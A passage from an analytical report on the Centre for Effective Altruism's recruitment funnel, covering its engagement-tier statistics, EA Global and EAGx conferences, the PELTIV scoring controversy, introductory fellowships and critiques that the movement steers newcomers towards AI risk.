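| 3. Actively involved | For example, attending an EAGx conference or finishing an online course or introductory fellowship | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 4. Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, or being a highly engaged member of a group CEA supports | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
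| 5. Actualising impact | Holding a high-impact job after earlier contact with CEA's programmes | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

The growth rates here come from the rounded counts. CEA gives 25% for each of the first three tiers, and rounding can explain the difference. It cannot explain some of the percentages that CEA prints for individual programmes:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth printed | Growth from the counts |
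|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGx and similar events | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |
| Fellowship graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |
| Highly engaged members, other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 135% | about 38% |

The last three figures appear to contain the same error. The 2025 figure of 84 is 233% of 36, which is an increase of 133%. The corrected growth rates for the pilot universities are still high, but the starting numbers were very small.

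For tiers 2 to 4, CEA looks only at what a person did in the year being counted. Someone who attended EA Global in 2024 and only clicked on a newsletter link in 2025 drops from tier 4 to tier 2. Anyone who qualifies for a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. CEA removes duplicates where it has names. It does not systematically identify website visitors or students at groups' introductory events, so it guesses at the rest of the overlap.

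Most of the growth in tier 2 may come from the website, where the number of people viewing three or more pages rose by about 9,200. CEA redesigned the site in the same period. That number could rise whether a redesign led visitors to read more or only spread the same text over more pages. On the forum, the number of people who logged in rose by 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell slightly.

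The fifth tier instead counts people who engaged with CEA's programmes at tiers 2 to 4 in the previous three calendar years and who hold a job this year that CEA classifies as high-impact from public LinkedIn data. This misses major donors and people whose good work does not show in a job title. CEA's data supply failed in November 2025, so the 20% growth figure is an extrapolation from earlier months.

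In the middle of the funnel, engagement grew faster than costs, which rose by 3% for tier 4 and fell by 7% for tier 3. Tier 2 costs rose by 24%, or by 59% including marketing and communications. CEA left its Community Building Grants out of both the growth and the cost figures, and thinks including them would have lowered growth somewhat.

In 2026 CEA is aiming for 10% growth in tiers 2 to 5. From the 2025 counts, that would mean roughly 64,000 people exploring and 3,000 in high-impact jobs. It has added growth targets of 15% for a first tier, people who hear of effective altruism, and up to 10% for a sixth, its leaders. The targets are lower than its recent growth because CEA wants to spend the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

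### Why the ratios are not conversion rates

In 2025 there was about one actively involved person for every six exploring (17%). The committing tier was about half the size of the active tier (49%), and the tier of people in high-impact jobs was a little over half the size of the committing tier (55%). Overall, there was about one person in a high-impact job for every 21 exploring, but these counts don't show that one in 21 people who explore will go on to such a job.

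The 2025 counts are a snapshot of a single year. A student who first clicks on a link in 2025 and finishes a course in 2026 appears in the 2025 figures only as an explorer. If a podcast had sent another 20,000 people to the website that year, the ratio of active people to explorers would have fallen from 17% to 13%, even though nobody had become less likely to get involved. To measure a conversion rate, CEA would have to follow the same people over several years, and McCurdy lists conversion tracking among the things CEA still cannot do properly.

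People can also enter the count without passing through the funnel's earlier stages. CEA estimates that about 30% of the growth in tier 5, or around 135 of the 450 people added, came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs and then engaged with its programmes for the first time. For example, a biosecurity researcher can be counted after clicking one link in the newsletter, without changing anything about their work.

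The counting rule probably inflates the last ratio too. Tier 4 includes 4,900 people, but the programmes listed for it had at most about 3,300 participants in 2025, of whom 2,943 attended EA Global. The other 1,600 most likely count as "committing" because LinkedIn shows them in a suitable job. If so, no more than about 1,100 of the 2,700 people in high-impact jobs took part in a tier 4 programme that year.

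Even a true conversion rate would not show how many of these career changes CEA caused. CEA says that it does not claim to have caused them all, and that many other programmes help people to make them. Its figures are reasonable evidence that more people are using its programmes, and that a couple of thousand recent users have jobs it considers valuable.

### The pilot university programme

CEA is also trying to widen the funnel at a few universities. In October 2024 it described a pilot with student groups at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Fifteen organisers took part, and their mentoring began in July instead of late August. They also met for a planning retreat in Boston, after which their average self-rated motivation for community building had risen from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10. A November workshop covered what to offer students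 after the introductory fellowship, when they often either act or lose interest.

By the 2026–27 academic year, CEA wants each group to have at least 50 students finishing the fellowship, 15 to 20 members attending conferences, and eight or more newly engaged people taking "significant actions" because of effective altruism. That would be about one person taking significant action for every six who finish the fellowship, a much higher rate than can be expected in most of the funnel.

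According to *Joris P's quick takes*, applications to the fellowship rose to an average of 32 per group in autumn 2024, from 14 the year before. Two of the groups had received none in 2023, so part of the rise came from groups starting up again. In 2025 the pilot groups had 235 graduates and 84 highly engaged members. If there were still ten groups, each averaged about 24 graduates, less than half the target, and eight highly engaged members. However, being highly engaged is a looser condition than taking a significant action.

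CEA chose the universities by the same logic as O'Keefe's plan, picking places whose graduates often become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. Joris, who ran the university team, added a personal comment that most of the talented people the movement needs are not at these few institutions, and that it is sad that such a small share of people have such outsized opportunities to shape the world. He still thought the extra effort at these universities was worthwhile now that hundreds of organisers elsewhere had basic support. He estimated that the pilot was taking about 20% of the team's time, and broad support at least 30%.

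McCurdy, a former organiser, received a list of 15 people from one old student group who now do important work on global catastrophic risks. McCurdy wrote that some of them are perhaps among the ten people with the most influence on American AI policy as it relates to those risks. McCurdy acknowledged that the median group does not achieve this. Nobody has established what the 15 would have done without their group.

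### Growth and the health of the movement

Zach and Oscar present growth as an answer to claims that the movement died after FTX. Early in 2025, a journalist who wanted to write that effective altruism was not dead told Zach they lacked the data to support it. Zach wrote that the movement now has "receipts" for that claim.

Harri Besceli, writing as hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, replied that effective altruism is dying in a way these numbers cannot measure. Besceli worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, and thinks the movement has become less interested in asking how to do the most good and more interested in steering people towards answers it already has. On this view, the funnel is part of the cause, because organisers whose success depends on members taking particular jobs have a reason to recommend those jobs.

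Besceli had helped create that incentive as manager of CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, judging groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful roles. Organisers often gave those same members career advice, and the organisers' funding could depend on what the members decided. Besceli now calls this a mistake, and compares the organisers to a university careers counsellor who keeps the job only if students enter certain professions. Besceli could not say how much the incentive had distorted the advice.

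Besceli thinks counting engagement is less distorting, but a drive for engagement may gradually lose people who accept the movement's principles and doubt its conclusions. They are harder to engage than people who already share its outlook. Besceli would also prefer that people who mainly want to recruit for AI safety do so openly. One commenter warned that counting job placements could turn the movement into mainly a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic.

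CEA shares some of these worries. In its growth report, it lists risks such as bad actors, a diluted culture and newcomers who have a bad experience, and says it held back programmes that were not ready to expand. McCurdy, who led the work on growth, told student organisers that this work was no reason to change their strategy. They should still advertise widely at the start of term and then concentrate on the few people who take the ideas most seriously, because groups that try to grow too much can defeat their own purpose.

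The case for growth is that the people who join do good with their careers and donations, and that many who would agree with the ideas have never heard of them. McCurdy cited a study at New York University which suggested that sympathetic students outnumbered those who were both sympathetic and familiar with effective altruism by more than five to one. McCurdy also told Besceli that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". This is a fair reply to anyone who wants the movement only to debate, but Besceli objects that organisers' success depends on which answer a student reaches. CEA kept its admission standard for EA Global, but that doesn't remove organisers' incentive to steer students towards a particular answer.

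Besceli's evidence of decline is thin. It consists largely of a Twitter poll, in which 70% of respondents called effective altruism an ideology, and of impressions of long-standing members who no longer join local groups or call themselves effective altruists. Several commenters had the opposite impression of the long-standing members they knew. One cited the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. Another replied that CEA adopted its growth strategy too late for that survey to reflect it.

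## EA Global and EAGx conferences

In 2025, about 60% of the people in the "committing to impact" tier of CEA's funnel attended an EA Global conference. CEA has surveyed conference attendees for years, and one team of organisers has tried to compare attendees with people who did not attend. As a result, there is more evidence about these conferences than about most of the movement's other recruiting.

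### From a summit to three kinds of event

EA Global began in August 2015, two years after the first Effective Altruism Summit. Staff recall in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) that there were three conferences that month, in California, Oxford and Melbourne. Until then, most members had known each other only online. The Melbourne event was small. At the California event, held at Google, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell sat on a panel about the risks of advanced AI. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Global* lists Musk, Bostrom and Russell among past speakers, along with people from other causes, such as the development economist Rachel Glennerster.

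Local organisers held the first two EAGx conferences on 30 April 2016, in Boston and Berkeley. The name copies TED and TEDx. Local teams choose the speakers and decide whom to admit. In 2024 CEA added the one-day EA Summits for newcomers. According to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026), the two formats had together drawn more than 24,500 attendees in 20 countries by April 2026. The largest event was EAGxBoston in 2022, with 935 people.

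The Centre for Effective Altruism counts each person once per row in these figures:

| | Attendees in 2024 | Attendees in 2025 | Events in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 3 |
| EAGx (including one similar student event) | 2,866 | 3,238 | 10 |
| EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | 9 |

EA Global: London 2025 was the largest conference in the main series, with 1,596 people. CEA attributes much of that year's growth to moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. For 2026 it again planned ten EAGx conferences, along with at least 22 Summits, so events for newcomers are expanding fastest. Four Summits fall between 5 and 13 December 2026, in Paris, Seattle, Boston and Bengaluru.

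Existential risk is prominent at these events, but its exact share of the programme is hard to determine. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that more than 400 people, about a quarter of the conference's attendees, filled the closing session in 2025 to hear William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss effective altruism and AI safety. CEA also has a staff member who leads its AI events. The four past talks featured on its conference page cover aid agencies, the screening of synthetic DNA to prevent pandemics, AI, and animal suffering. CEA chose those four for display, so they don't reliably show how much of a whole programme each topic takes up.

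### How a weekend can redirect a career

CEA's mentors present conferences to student groups as a good next step, so a student who has finished a reading course and is wondering about a career in AI safety may already have had a mentor suggest one. Some groups hold an evening where members fill in their applications together.

The application form is short and asks about the applicant's work or plans. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) or the local team reads it and aims to answer within two weeks. A ticket for EA Global normally costs $500, but students and people looking for work can ask for a free one, and most EAGx conferences have a free option. Applicants can also request help with travel on the form. CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* says that asking for travel help will not hurt their chances of admission, though CEA turns down some requests. A commenter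 on *What is the admissions bar for EA Global* remembers that most attendees could claim back flights and accommodation before FTX collapsed.

One or two weeks before the conference, the student gets access to Swapcard, an app where attendees post profiles saying what they do and what help they want or can offer. They can look through everyone else's profiles and request a meeting at a set time and place. CEA forbids using the app or the meetings for romantic purposes, and discourages attendees from heavily promoting their own products.

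These one-on-ones take up much of the weekend. CEA's team estimated that more than 10,000 meetings took place at London 2025. If each involved two people, attendees averaged about twelve or thirteen meetings. A student can ask a researcher which skills to learn first, and an employer can meet several possible recruits in an afternoon. The app also has a jobs board. Amy Labenz, CEA's director of events, used to collect photos of people at the moment they got hired. Karolina Sarek, who co-founded a charity incubator, says she consistently met some of her most promising candidates at EA Global.

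Afterwards the student can message the new contacts through the app. CEA sends a survey after the event and another about six months later.

*10 Years of EA Global* includes staff stories that illustrate this recruitment. Frances Lorenz came from Canada to the 2021 London conference with "no clue" what to do. Sawyer Bernath, who ran an organisation supporting research on existential risk, got in touch after seeing that Lorenz was trying to build a community around AI safety. Robert Harling's route took longer, beginning at the 2019 London conference, which Harling attended with a student group, feeling anxious and mostly staying with friends. At the online conference during the pandemic, Harling booked eleven one-on-ones, and by 2023 was working full-time for the Cambridge group and using the conference to look for people to hire. Shortly after the 2024 London conference, CEA invited Harling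 to apply to run EA Global.

Angelina Li volunteered at a Boston conference in 2017 and did well enough that Labenz wrote down Li's name. Five years later, Labenz asked whether Li would consider joining the team. Li believes that neither that job nor the next one at CEA would have come about otherwise. The account is believable, and Li is better placed than anyone to judge. But CEA, which runs the conferences, collected these stories from its own staff, so it naturally heard from people whom the conferences had led to CEA. The stories don't show how many attendees moved into research or policy on existential risk.

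Li also describes organizing a 2022 panel on aquatic animals that included Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla of the Shrimp Welfare Project. 80,000 Hours then featured the project on its podcast, and the project began to attract much more attention. Li says that researchers who had identified the problem, an incubator that had started the charity, and several funders also contributed. Anyone crediting the panel with the result would therefore face the problem of shared credit that Sempere described.

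### Who gets in

CEA says it looks for people who are committed to the movement's ideas and who seem most able to help each other make progress. EA Global therefore sometimes admits newcomers whose professions would be useful to other attendees. EAGx asks for less commitment and favours people who live nearby. EAGxNYC's organisers considered a new approach but kept the usual one because they had little time. They gave preference to locals and to people already active in the field, and planned largely around the number of useful connections attendees might make.

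In 2024 CEA accepted 84% of applications to EA Global, which surprised at least one commenter who had inferred a much lower rate from complaints on the movement's forum. With so few rejections, most of the selection must happen when people decide whether to apply. CEA tries to counter this by telling anyone unsure to apply anyway. Another commenter said that admission depends on how strongly a staff member with a thousand applications to read believes, based on three short answers, that attending would help. According to this commenter, many people with no achievements in effective altruism got in, while some with impressive ones did not.

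One of the people CEA turned away was a doctor who had been involved in effective altruism for more than ten years. *My personal story of rejection from EA Global* describes how the author changed career around 2012, when the movement's main advice was earning to give, then went through medical school and residency while doing some independent projects. The author tried to rejoin the community in late 2021 but was rejected from the London conference. An application for the Washington conference in April 2022 went unanswered for four months. After the author wrote publicly about being disillusioned, a sympathetic CEA staff member offered feedback and tips on getting involved again.

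The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives a general defence of its admissions approach in *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*. It acknowledges that people who work in all kinds of jobs and donate have been the movement's "lifeblood", but says EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. This makes sense for an event that works partly as a job market, but it is hard on people who chose a career on the movement's own earlier advice. CEA pointed them to EAGx, which had broader admission standards and served about twice as many people as EA Global at the time. By 2025 EAGx had only 10% more attendees than EA Global, though the new Summits gave people another option.

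Some critics would drop admissions altogether. They note that large academic and medical conferences take 10,000 people or more, so EA Global is small by choice. Staff replied that they had considered a bigger, more open event and might still hold one. They worried that attendees would spend less of their time on the most valuable conversations, and the advisers they polled, including leaders of the movement's organisations, preferred selective events. Those leaders come partly to hire, so their preference is understandable, but such a poll leaves out rejected applicants. Busy researchers can also decline meeting requests. A larger crowd would mean more requests to sort through, but that is less of a burden than a weekend of unwanted conversations.

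The selectivity has also hurt the movement's reputation. Linda Kinstler reported in 1843 magazine (*The good delusion* (2022)) that even CEA's picnics required an application. Simon Jenkins, who had founded a group in Birmingham, told her that the movement had become more "rigorously controlled" and more openly elitist. Jenkins had failed for years to get a job at its organisations, which may have influenced his view. He also recalled a pub event where someone announced that any Oxbridge graduate could get involved.

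### The PELTIV score

The most serious complaint about how CEA judged attendees came from Carla Zoe Cremer, a former public face of effective altruism in Germany who went on to study existential risk at Oxford. In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she wrote that someone had leaked her a CEA document in 2019 that described a trial score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Staff were to score conference attendees and build a database of promising people, which CEA would share with 80,000 Hours. One table was for potential donors, and another was for people who might work for the movement.

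The criteria included integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, IQ and being "value-aligned", which roughly meant sharing the movement's outlook. The document used real people as test cases, including some Cremer knew. It equated 13 PELTIV points with 1,000 "pledge equivalents" or 3 million "aligned dollars".

Cremer acknowledged that the document was a draft, and its creators had labelled one table "crappy" and "uncalibrated". Under the provisional weights, candidates gained points for IQ only above 120 and lost points for an average IQ of 100. People working on global poverty or climate change scored low, and people working on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest.

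When Cremer confronted the person behind the score, he told her that CEA had dropped it. He agreed that the community should know about the experiment, but Cremer wrote that nobody ever told its members. She thought other measures, such as counting "highly engaged" members, had replaced the score.

Readers on the movement's forum then asked CEA what information it was collecting about attendees, whether it used this to assess individuals, and which organisations received it. CEA did not reply in that discussion. One reader reasonably defended keeping such a database, pointing out that charities such as Greenpeace keep records of likely supporters and contact the promising ones more often. Another doubted that such lists usually include IQ, and asked how staff could judge it from a short conversation.

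Cremer's account suggests that in 2019 some people at CEA saw a conference partly as a place to find recruits for particular causes, and would have ranked a student of AI above an equally able student of global health. Few attendees could have known this. The account does not show that a PELTIV score ever decided anyone's admission. Cremer later asked MacAskill for more transparency about how the movement decides whom to invite to conferences, one of several reforms she proposed. Kinstler reports that Cremer came away feeling she had achieved little.

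### What attendees report

CEA has mainly measured a conference by the number of new connections attendees make. It defines a connection as a person whom the attendee would now feel comfortable asking for a favour, and estimates the total by multiplying the average number reported by the number of attendees. Since 2018 EA Global has had more than 18,000 attendees and 155,000 reported connections, or between eight and nine per attendee. Attendees rated their satisfaction with the conferences at 8.6 out of 10 on average. They rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time, with some estimates as high as fifteen times.

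These scores are impressive, and attendees probably don't feel they wasted their weekend, but the scores are weaker evidence about careers. People who expected little from a conference mostly didn't apply. Those who came had just spent a weekend with friendly people who shared their values, and many believe that such events do good. Attendees also had to compare the conference with other uses of their time, which requires a difficult guess. Someone who would otherwise have revised for an exam can sincerely answer "five times" and still take the same job.

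Attendees' satisfaction probably has a lot to do with the other people there. SEADS, a Swiss group of data scientists within the movement, analysed the surveys from 2016 to 2020 for CEA. Attendees' willingness to recommend a conference correlated more strongly with feeling welcome and meeting new people than with enjoying the talks. One reader warned that the cause might run the other way, since people who are enjoying the weekend for any reason may feel more welcome and talk to more strangers.

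Counts of attendees in high-impact jobs, like those in CEA's fifth tier, have the same problem. One commenter on the forum had already moved into biosecurity when they went to EA Global in 2023, their first since 2016, to talk to people about it.

CEA says the conferences cost $500 to $2,000 per person to run, with EA Global towards the top of that range. The average for EA Global fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600 in 2024, after CEA found cheaper venues and cut dinners and snacks, and it fell again in 2025. At $1,600, a full-price ticket covers less than a third of the cost, and each reported connection costs nearly $190. If one attendee in twenty makes a career change that would not otherwise have happened, each change costs $32,000, which looks cheap compared with a salary. If only one in two hundred does, each change costs $320,000. The number of connections and the satisfaction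 scores could be the same in both cases.

### A comparison group in Australia

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise EAGxAustralia in Melbourne in September 2023, tried to measure its effect without asking people what they thought of it. They surveyed attendees and a comparison group of non-attendees, drawn mainly from the mailing list and Facebook groups, before the conference and again about six months later. Both surveys were completed by 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees, after about 42% of each group dropped out in between. Everyone who finished received a sticker and could direct 50 Australian dollars to a charity.

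Twenty numerical questions covered donations, events attended, how important effective altruism was to the person's life, how much priority various causes deserved (including AI risk), and how recently the person had volunteered, read the forum or applied for a job in the movement. Another question asked people to describe their plans for improving the world. Fodor and Tidmarsh then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among attendees. If attendees go from four events to six and the comparison group goes from three to four, the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 event.

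Only donations showed a statistically significant effect. Attendees' donations over six months rose by $43 on average while non-attendees' fell by $1,263, a difference of $1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this effect was real, because many Australians donate in June, at the end of the tax year, and June fell within the period covered by the first survey but not the second. Without the donors who seemed to fit this pattern, the difference shrank to $341 and was no longer significant. The written answers about plans showed no clear pattern either. For most measures, the two organisers thought they could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

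The groups were quite different from the start. Attendees had been to more events (5.7 against 3.1), had donated less and had applied for far more jobs and grants, probably because more of them were students. The method allows for different starting points but assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. Students and settled professionals may well have changed by different amounts.

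The sample was also small. One of the movement's survey researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on its scales, about the size of the differences it seemed to find. A shift of that size could mean that one person in five had become noticeably more active. Detecting such a shift reliably would take around 200 people in each group.

Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant effect on friendships, which is harder to explain away. Before the conference, attendees knew on average 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, which is close to CEA's definition of a connection. If a conference adds eight or nine lasting connections, as the reports from EA Global suggest, that number should have risen by about two thirds, a change large enough to detect even in a small sample. Perhaps this EAGx produced far fewer connections than a typical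 EA Global. More likely, many attendees would not ask a favour in March of everyone they had liked in September.

 Connections that feel solid on the last evening of a conference can fade within months if neither person follows them up.

A member of CEA's events team welcomed the study and called the lack of effect on friendships and donations interesting, but the team did not expect to change its approach. It runs EAGx to prompt concrete changes of plan, such as a new job or collaborator, and believes that much of the value comes from a few people. If one attendee in ten had such an experience, the sample would include about four such people, too few to noticeably change an average. Fodor and Tidmarsh accepted this possibility, but thought it would be surprising if nothing they measured showed an effect while most of what they had not measured improved substantially.

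Other readers suggested that many attendees were already doing all they could. A single parent may have no more evenings to give, and someone who already works for the movement and donates 10% can hardly become more engaged. Such people could still do more good by switching to a better project, but questions about events and podcasts would not measure that. First-time attendees may have more room to change. One reader, who now works in community building, said their first EAGx had dramatically changed their career, while a second conference had been useful but much less important.

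Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed a randomised trial as the next step. Organisers would take about sixty applicants on the borderline of admission, admit half at random and survey everyone six months later. This would remove the differences between the groups, but sixty people are too few to detect rare career changes. Suppose that 5% of such applicants would change career anyway and that the conference raises this to 10%. On average, there would be three changes among those admitted and one or two among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. EA Global could reach that number only by pooling several years of borderline applicants.

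Borderline applicants may also respond differently from the people CEA most wants to admit. Randomly excluding strong applicants would solve that problem, but one of the study's organisers thought the drawbacks were too great, and a reader worried that rejection already drives some people away from the movement. Another reader thought a reliable answer would easily justify the drawbacks. The organiser suggested instead following people who are accepted to any of the conferences but don't attend. There were too few of them in Australia, but several years of EA Global and EAGx might provide enough. Researchers would need to ask why each person stayed away, because someone who missed the conference with flu makes a better comparison than someone who had just started a new job.

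## The introductory fellowship and the charge that it hides its aims

Many students take an introductory fellowship, a reading course, before they attend a conference or consider changing career. Student groups rely on these fellowships to find committed members. Some critics see them as part of a deception in which the movement attracts people by appealing to their concern about global poverty and then steers them towards existential risk.

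### From Harvard to an online course

Harvard's undergraduate group had offered a fellowship since about 2012, but by 2018 nobody was really coordinating it. That summer a student took charge, archived the old materials and created a nine-week course called the Arete Fellowship, after a Greek word for excellence. Each week the fellows read for about an hour, filled in a short form and talked for an hour over dinner. In the first school year 43 of 45 fellows finished, and about half stayed involved in the club to some degree. The group shared its materials for free, and groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities soon adopted them.

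The online version began in 2020. According to *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (Chua and Abele, 2021), Stanford's group opened its introductory fellowship to people anywhere in the world, and Oxford's did the same with a more advanced one. CEA helped both groups, and its own online programme grew out of that work. The programme had 959 participants in the first half of 2021, and from that August it started a new round every month. Survey respondents from two earlier rounds rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9.15 out of 10 on average. But only about 30% of participants usually answered these surveys, and people who dropped out or disliked the course were probably less likely to reply.

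The organizers soon stopped calling the online course a fellowship. The reason given in the comments on Chua and Abele's announcement was that people expect a fellowship to be selective, intensive and funded, so the name sounded misleading and could damage the movement's reputation. A member proposed in November 2022 that student groups change the name too, according to the EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* page. Groups at Columbia and Princeton were still using "fellowship" in 2025 and 2026.

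The Centre for Effective Altruism counts people who finish:

| Graduates | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships at groups with CEA's general support | about 650 | about 700 |
| Fellowships at the pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
| CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 |

If nobody is counted twice, the total rose 29%, from about 1,320 to about 1,700. The online row may include more advanced courses, and the table leaves out groups that CEA does not support.

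### Applying and taking part

Applying to the introductory fellowship takes very little effort. Columbia Effective Altruism's *Columbia EA Arete Fellowship Application Fall 2025* (2025) puts the time needed at about six minutes. Applications closed on a Sunday, and the group promised decisions the next day. An older form for the online course, Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA VP*, mainly tested commitment. Applicants were asked whether they were at least 90% confident of finishing the reading, at two hours a week or more, and whether they would attend at least seven of the eight discussions.

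According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning*, groups most often accept many applicants and split them into discussion groups of two to five, each led by a facilitator. In online fellowships, facilitators spend one to three hours a week preparing with a written guide. They need not be experts, and in 2021 Yale used some whose only experience of effective altruism was the previous term's fellowship. Harvard EA describes a later format that gives fellows less to do beforehand, with two-hour meetings in which they spend about half the time reading.

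Groups have learned to recruit early. Brown's organisers received 89 applications in the summer, 31 in the autumn and 47 in the spring. About 38% of applicants had heard of the course through the university's daily email and 20% at the activities fair. Bluhm (2026), in *College students*, urges other groups to run an online summer course for students who have not yet arrived on campus. These students want to make friends and don't belong to any clubs yet, which gives the group what Bluhm calls a "first mover's advantage". Princeton had more than 130 sign-ups for summer 2026, and ten facilitators to run 14 discussion groups.

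Summer courses may also keep more people. *Why student groups should run summer fellowships* describes a group where 15 people started in summer 2021, 12 finished and 6 stayed involved, 5 of them first-year students. That spring, 17 had finished and 4 had stayed. Chance could easily explain a gap between groups this small. New students who are looking for friends may also be more likely to stay in whatever club they join first. A drawback of starting early is that some students will hear this club's career advice before anyone else's on campus.

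### The syllabus week by week

CEA's course page, *Introductory program*, and the *Introductory Fellowship* page of the group at Williams College, which more or less follows the same curriculum, show the order of topics:

- Week 1, "The effectiveness mindset": why it matters to think carefully about spending time and money on others.
- Week 2, "Differences in impact": how much more some efforts achieve than others, with global poverty as the main example.
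- Week 3, "Radical empathy": whether the suffering of animals counts, along with expected value and impartial altruism.
- Week 4, "Our final century?": existential risk, including the risk from a future pandemic.
- Weeks 5 and 6: longtermism, then AI.
- Weeks 7 and 8: participants' own doubts and criticisms, then how they personally could help.

An older eight-week syllabus introduced existential risk in week 5. It listed AI first, ahead of pandemics, global governance, climate change and nuclear security, and featured Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as that week's organisation. Criticisms of the movement came in week 6, a comparison of causes in week 7 and career planning in week 8. The current course reaches existential risk a week earlier, but uses pandemics to introduce it. Both versions openly list AI as a topic, but a student who finished only the first three weeks of the current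 course would have a very incomplete idea of what the movement's most committed members work on.

The advertising varies more. Yale Effective Altruism's advertisement for the fellowship names AI risk, engineered pandemics and nuclear security. Brown Effective Altruism's advertisement for autumn 2021 opened by asking whether students were interested in "having a large social impact". An old application form from Harvard Effective Altruism began with smallpox eradication, the campaign against slavery, germ theory and the Green Revolution. CEA's course page lists five questions for participants to explore. One is about preventing the next pandemic and another is about how climate change compares with other risks, but none mentions AI.

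### Yale's test of its application scores

Yale's group was one of the few that recommended admitting fellows selectively, partly because people might try harder if they knew someone else had wanted their place. Several students who had barely got in then became very involved, so the group's organisers checked whether the scores they gave applicants were useful. They published the results in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* (McCurdy and Woodside, 2021).

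Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the group admitted the 15 or so with the highest totals. For each of four cohorts, McCurdy and Woodside ranked the admitted students again by how engaged they later became. Becoming the group's president ranked highest, followed by joining its executive team. Attending regularly ranked above facilitating a later fellowship, and dropping out for good ranked last.

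They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of students and d is the difference between a student's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Cohort | Interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
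|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, but the intervals are very wide. A rough pooling of the four, weighted by precision, gives a correlation of about −0.04, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.30. A strong positive correlation among the admitted students therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

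A reader pointed out that the study covered only people with high scores, and compared it to a study of professional basketball players. Height hardly predicts pay among them because nearly all are tall, but a team would still be foolish to ignore height when recruiting. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the spring cohorts they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They knew of only about three rejected applicants who had later become involved, all after reapplying and completing the fellowship, so they saw little point in tracking this group. They suspected that the fellowship makes people more engaged and that rejection discourages them. If so, Yale may have been losing good members for no benefit.

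At the London School of Economics, total scores did not predict engagement either, although some of their components did better. Yale decided to admit everyone above a baseline, up to 30 people, and to guarantee the rest a later place if they applied again. To meet the baseline, applicants had to complete the form, attend the interview, commit the time and avoid saying anything that directly conflicted with effective altruism. The last condition mildly filters applicants by opinion, even though the course encourages people to make up their own minds.

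One commenter warned that a group that admits only very keen applicants may achieve little that wouldn't have happened without it. McCurdy and Woodside acknowledged that students' engagement with a club is a weak guide to the careers they later choose.

### Gleiberman's two registers

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that the movement has concealed its aims. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism has presented itself differently to the public and to committed members from the beginning. Its public books, talks and articles were about giving to charities that help the world's poor, while in forums where committed members talked to each other, the priority was existential risk from AI. According to Gleiberman, the leaders designed the movement so that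 vague phrases such as "doing good" let both projects share a name, and the funnel led some recruits from the first to the second in small steps.

Gleiberman spent four years reading what the movement published online and collected more than 12,000 texts. The paper draws on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums, and on web archives, which preserve deleted pages. Gleiberman also traced grants but did not interview members, expecting them to be less candid in interviews than on the forums because CEA advises members on how to talk to outsiders. Relying on texts was sensible for finding out what leaders believed in 2011, since a post from that year is better evidence than a recollection, but it is a poor way to find out what newcomers understood, because few of them would have written about it.

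The argument depends on words that mean different things to different audiences. Two of Gleiberman's examples are:

- Impartiality: to the public, it means that distance doesn't matter. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a pond should make a similar sacrifice for a child overseas. To the core, it means mainly that time doesn't matter, so the huge number of possible future people comes first.
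- Cause neutrality: to the public, it means giving where money does the most good, which is more likely to be malaria nets than research on the disease that killed a relative. To the core, it means that global poverty is itself just a familiar cause, and that reducing existential risk has a higher expected value.

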